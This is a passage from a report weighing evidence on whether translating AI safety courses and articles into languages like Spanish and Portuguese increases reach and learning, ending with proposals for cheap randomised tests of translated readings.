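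Newer projects have mostly reported what they produced. *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* gives the number of words Tlön had translated into Spanish but not how many people had read them. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Spanish* page, last edited in March 2026, lists more than 50 posts. Several look back on conferences or retreats, but none appears to be a review of how many people used a translation. For courses, the clearest report is still that Marques had almost nobody to use his Portuguese curriculum when he finished it.

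The video figures are larger but no easier to compare. YouTube's figure of 25% of watch time covers only creators who chose to add other languages. The French video that CeSIA advised on got three million views in a month, but it had no English original.

Wikipedia publishes page views for every article in every language, so anyone could compare, for free, how many views per speaker the article on AI alignment received in English, Spanish and Polish over the same twelve months. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Because the articles differ in length and quality, it would measure interest in the subject more than the success of a translation, but it would help a funder choose between languages.

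### The same course in two languages

Better-matched figures exist for courses on other subjects. Coursera's *AI For Everyone*, Andrew Ng's general AI course for beginners, had about 2.6 million enrolments. *IA Para Todos (Español)*, the same course in Spanish, had about 65,000, or one for every 40 in English. Even if three times as many people can study in English as in Spanish, the English edition had about 13 times as many enrolments relative to its potential audience. The Spanish edition was also growing slowly, gaining 60 learners while the total that Coursera listed beside Ng's name rose by about 10,000.

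Spanish speakers can take the English edition too, so some of the 2.6 million may be people in Mexico or Spain who preferred it or didn't notice the Spanish one. The Spanish edition may also have been available for less time and promoted less. Among reviewers, 87% gave the Spanish edition five stars, compared with 82% for the English, but only about 2% of learners in either language left a review.

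The World Health Organization (WHO) published an introductory course on COVID-19 in English in January 2020, and within two months staff and volunteers had produced versions in 12 other languages. *Global Reach of an Online COVID-19 Course in Multiple Languages on OpenWHO* (Utunen, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Spanish version, released two weeks after the English one, overtook it in March.

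| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| *AI for Everyone*: enrolments | 2,627,078 | 65,004 |
| *AI for Everyone*: five-star reviews | 82% | 87% |
| WHO course: enrolments by 25 March 2020 | 88,988 | 118,754 |
| WHO course: learners who opened every item | 2.9% | 36.4% |

Language may have had little to do with the very large gap in completion. The WHO released the English course in parts over several weeks, so the first learners had to keep coming back to finish it, while most of the other versions came out complete. The course had no quiz, so a learner "completed" it by opening each item.

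The way the WHO released the course can't fully explain the Spanish version's higher completion rate. Utunen and colleagues' totals imply that the remaining 11 versions together had a completion rate of about 12%, a third of the Spanish rate, even though the WHO released most of them complete too. In Ecuador, the country with the most Spanish enrolments, over a fifth of the learners who gave their background worked for the health ministry. Perhaps their employer told them to take the course. If so, an AI safety group might gain more from one ministry that assigns its course to staff than from a better translation.

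Enrolment figures can also mislead about who needs a course in a given language. More people took the Serbian version in Ecuador, Chile and Colombia than in Serbia, and the Indian sign language version was used most in Baghdad. Many of these people had presumably clicked on the wrong course. In the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, 6,539 people enrolled in the English version and only 313 in the Hindi version. The Hindi version came out later, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that Indian students will switch to a Hindi course as soon as one exists.

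Later WHO figures are more encouraging for small languages. *Expanding Multilingual Learning as a Pathway to Equity during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Utunen, Attias and colleagues, 2023) covers the same course after it had grown to 45 versions and more than a million enrolments. Most versions drew their learners mainly from countries where many native speakers live, which is consistent with people using them to study in their own language. But *Preparing to Respond to the Next Pandemic* reports that participants in the WHO's infection-control courses were mainly English and Spanish speakers, even though the WHO had translated them into several languages.

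Completion also varied between those courses, from 55% for one on preventing infection to 85% for one on protective equipment, even though both came from the same organisation on the same platform. A group that compares its Spanish course on AI governance with someone else's English course on alignment therefore can't attribute any difference in completion to language.

*Multilingual Approach to COVID* describes how WHO staff made versions more comparable. They counted only enrolments in the first four weeks after each version came out, then divided each language's count by the number of topics available in it. Tlön could use the same method for its newest Spanish translations, and would need only the original authors' view counts for the same four weeks.

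An English course's records are a poor guide to demand for a translation. *Improving understanding of disease control implementation research through a mooc* describes a free online course in English whose learners came mostly from English-speaking countries. South American learners told the organisers that English was shutting people out, so the enrolment figures may have understated interest among Spanish and French speakers. The organisers then had the course translated into all six official UN languages. The survey in Rio de Janeiro faced the same problem, and BlueDot would too if it judged interest in Brazil from its Brazilian applicants.

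### Learning in a first language

The best evidence on whether people learn more in their own language comes from Sweden, where most students read English well. Researchers there translated an online programming course from the United States into Swedish and randomly assigned students to one version or the other. The students studied without a teacher, and all had said they could read both languages at an intermediate level or better.

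Of the 1,129 students in the English version, 71% never attempted an end-of-module test, compared with 57% of the 1,134 in the Swedish version. Across all students, the Swedish group answered an average of 7.2 of the 42 questions correctly and the English group 4.2. Most of that gap came from the higher dropout rate in the English version. Among students who attempted at least one test, the Swedish group averaged 16.9 and the English group 14.3.

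Fewer students completed the English version, even among those who considered themselves equally good at both languages, though many of them presumably could have. Ramiro had said much the same about Brazilians. The result weakens the argument that a translation is unnecessary wherever the audience reads English.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers let students switch versions and then excluded the 212 who did, most of whom had moved from Swedish to English. This removed students who preferred English from the Swedish group and students who preferred Swedish from the English group, making the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The students also took the tests in the language of their course, so someone who understood the material but misread an English question lost the mark. Two smaller experiments, one with Dutch engineering students and one with French students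 of law and engineering, asked the questions in the students' first language and still found that students learned less from English.

Studies that compare grades in existing university programmes have more mixed results. Some in Spain, Italy and South Korea found no disadvantage in studying in English, while others in Spain, Turkey and the Netherlands found one. Most of these students had chosen their language, and people who choose English are often good at it. A teacher can also stop to explain a word, which may be why classes show smaller effects than a course people take alone. If so, translation would help most with reading at home and least with a discussion led by a good facilitator.

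Where people know less English, a translation can change who takes part. *Inclusive Mobile Learning* (Moletsane, Asher and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,931 people in northern Uganda who took an engineering course by radio and mobile phone. Learners could choose English, the local language Leb Lango, or a mixture. Overall, 26% chose Leb Lango alone, but the share was 52% among those who had left school in the first four years of primary and 4% among those who had reached upper secondary school.

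The Leb Lango group started with lower test scores than the English group, 44% against 51%, but improved faster and did about as well in the final exam. These learners chose their own language, so the faster improvement may reflect their low starting point or their motivation. Moletsane and colleagues included only the 1,326 learners who had attempted at least eight of the course's nine steps, so the test results leave out everyone who gave up early, perhaps because of the language.

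Learners who could use both languages, however, mostly chose English. *Language Preferences and Practices in Multilingual EdTech* (2026) looks at the roughly 400 learners who tried both during the course. Of these, 63% started in English and 68% finished in it, and most of those who started in Leb Lango had moved to English by the end. The translators found no common Leb Lango words for some technical terms and used rare or complicated ones, so English may have been easier for learners who had studied science at school. Usman had the same difficulty in Hausa. An AI safety site could offer the translation and the English side by side and let readers switch, which would also show the editors which translated pages readers leave for the English version.

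There is less research on video. *Effects of Subtitles, Complexity, and Language Proficiency on Learning* found that students' command of the language substantially affected how much they learned from online course videos, but subtitles made no overall difference. English subtitles still require students to understand English, so this isn't evidence against translated subtitles. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI-generated teaching videos, cites a study in which students learned about as much from AI-generated videos as from human-made ones but enjoyed the AI-generated ones less. It also notes that few large studies compare ways of offering a course in several languages.

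### The English programmes have no baseline either

Even with perfect figures for a Portuguese course, a funder could not tell whether it works as well as the English one, because nobody has measured the effect of the English one. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews the published results of 17 programmes, including BlueDot, that train people in AI safety or place them in the field. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

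BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. It didn't define the term or say how many graduates the figure covered. If a Brazilian course reported 15%, nobody could tell whether it had done worse or only used a stricter definition.

People who apply to these programmes are already interested, so many might have entered the field anyway. At MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, 30% of former participants said they would have taken part without being paid. Someone who finishes a translated course might likewise have entered the field without any course, or might have taken the English one instead.

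Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Critics replied that a few outstanding participants account for most of a programme's impact, and that this method doesn't measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, and a funder could still use the method to learn whether more places are worth paying for.

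This method would be hard to apply to translated courses, because most struggle to fill their places and so have few narrowly rejected applicants to follow. AI Safety Türkiye is an exception, with nearly twice as many applicants as places. ML4Good, whose training camp ran in Brazil in 2024, published its own impact assessment after the audit appeared and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

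### A cheap test

Some commenters on the audit wanted programmes to choose among good applicants by lottery. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that time was short and that mentors would not accept participants they had not chosen. A test of translation avoids both objections because it can give everyone a place and randomize only the language of the readings.

A Brazilian course could accept applicants who read both languages and give half of them the English readings and half the Portuguese. The two halves would be mixed in the same discussion groups, with the same facilitators, and would discuss the material in Portuguese. Everyone would take a five-minute quiz in Portuguese before each meeting, because the discussion could even out the scores. The organisers would also record who finished and who applied for another course within six months. They should publish these measures in advance and count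 everyone in the half they were first assigned to, even if they switch or drop out.

One course is too small for this comparison, though, because with 20 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of 30 percentage points in completion. The organisers would need about 370 participants, or 46 groups of eight, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from AI Safety Collab's 54% to 68%, which is about the size of the Swedish difference in dropout. Portuguese and Spanish courses would have to pool their results over several rounds.

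A test of a single article would be quicker. The organisers could recruit 525 Brazilian students who read English and randomly give each one the English original, an unedited machine translation, or the same translation after a knowledgeable person had reviewed it. Everyone would then answer ten questions in Portuguese. With 175 readers per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is about twice the average effect in randomised education studies, so the test could easily miss a smaller difference. At $5 a reader, it would cost about $2,600, less than reviewing one curriculum in the budget above, and would help show whether that review is worth paying for.

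The same test without the English version would suit people who know no English. A group could find out which version attracts more people by spending equal sums advertising the English and Portuguese pages in randomly chosen Brazilian cities, then counting how many visitors reach the last paragraph.
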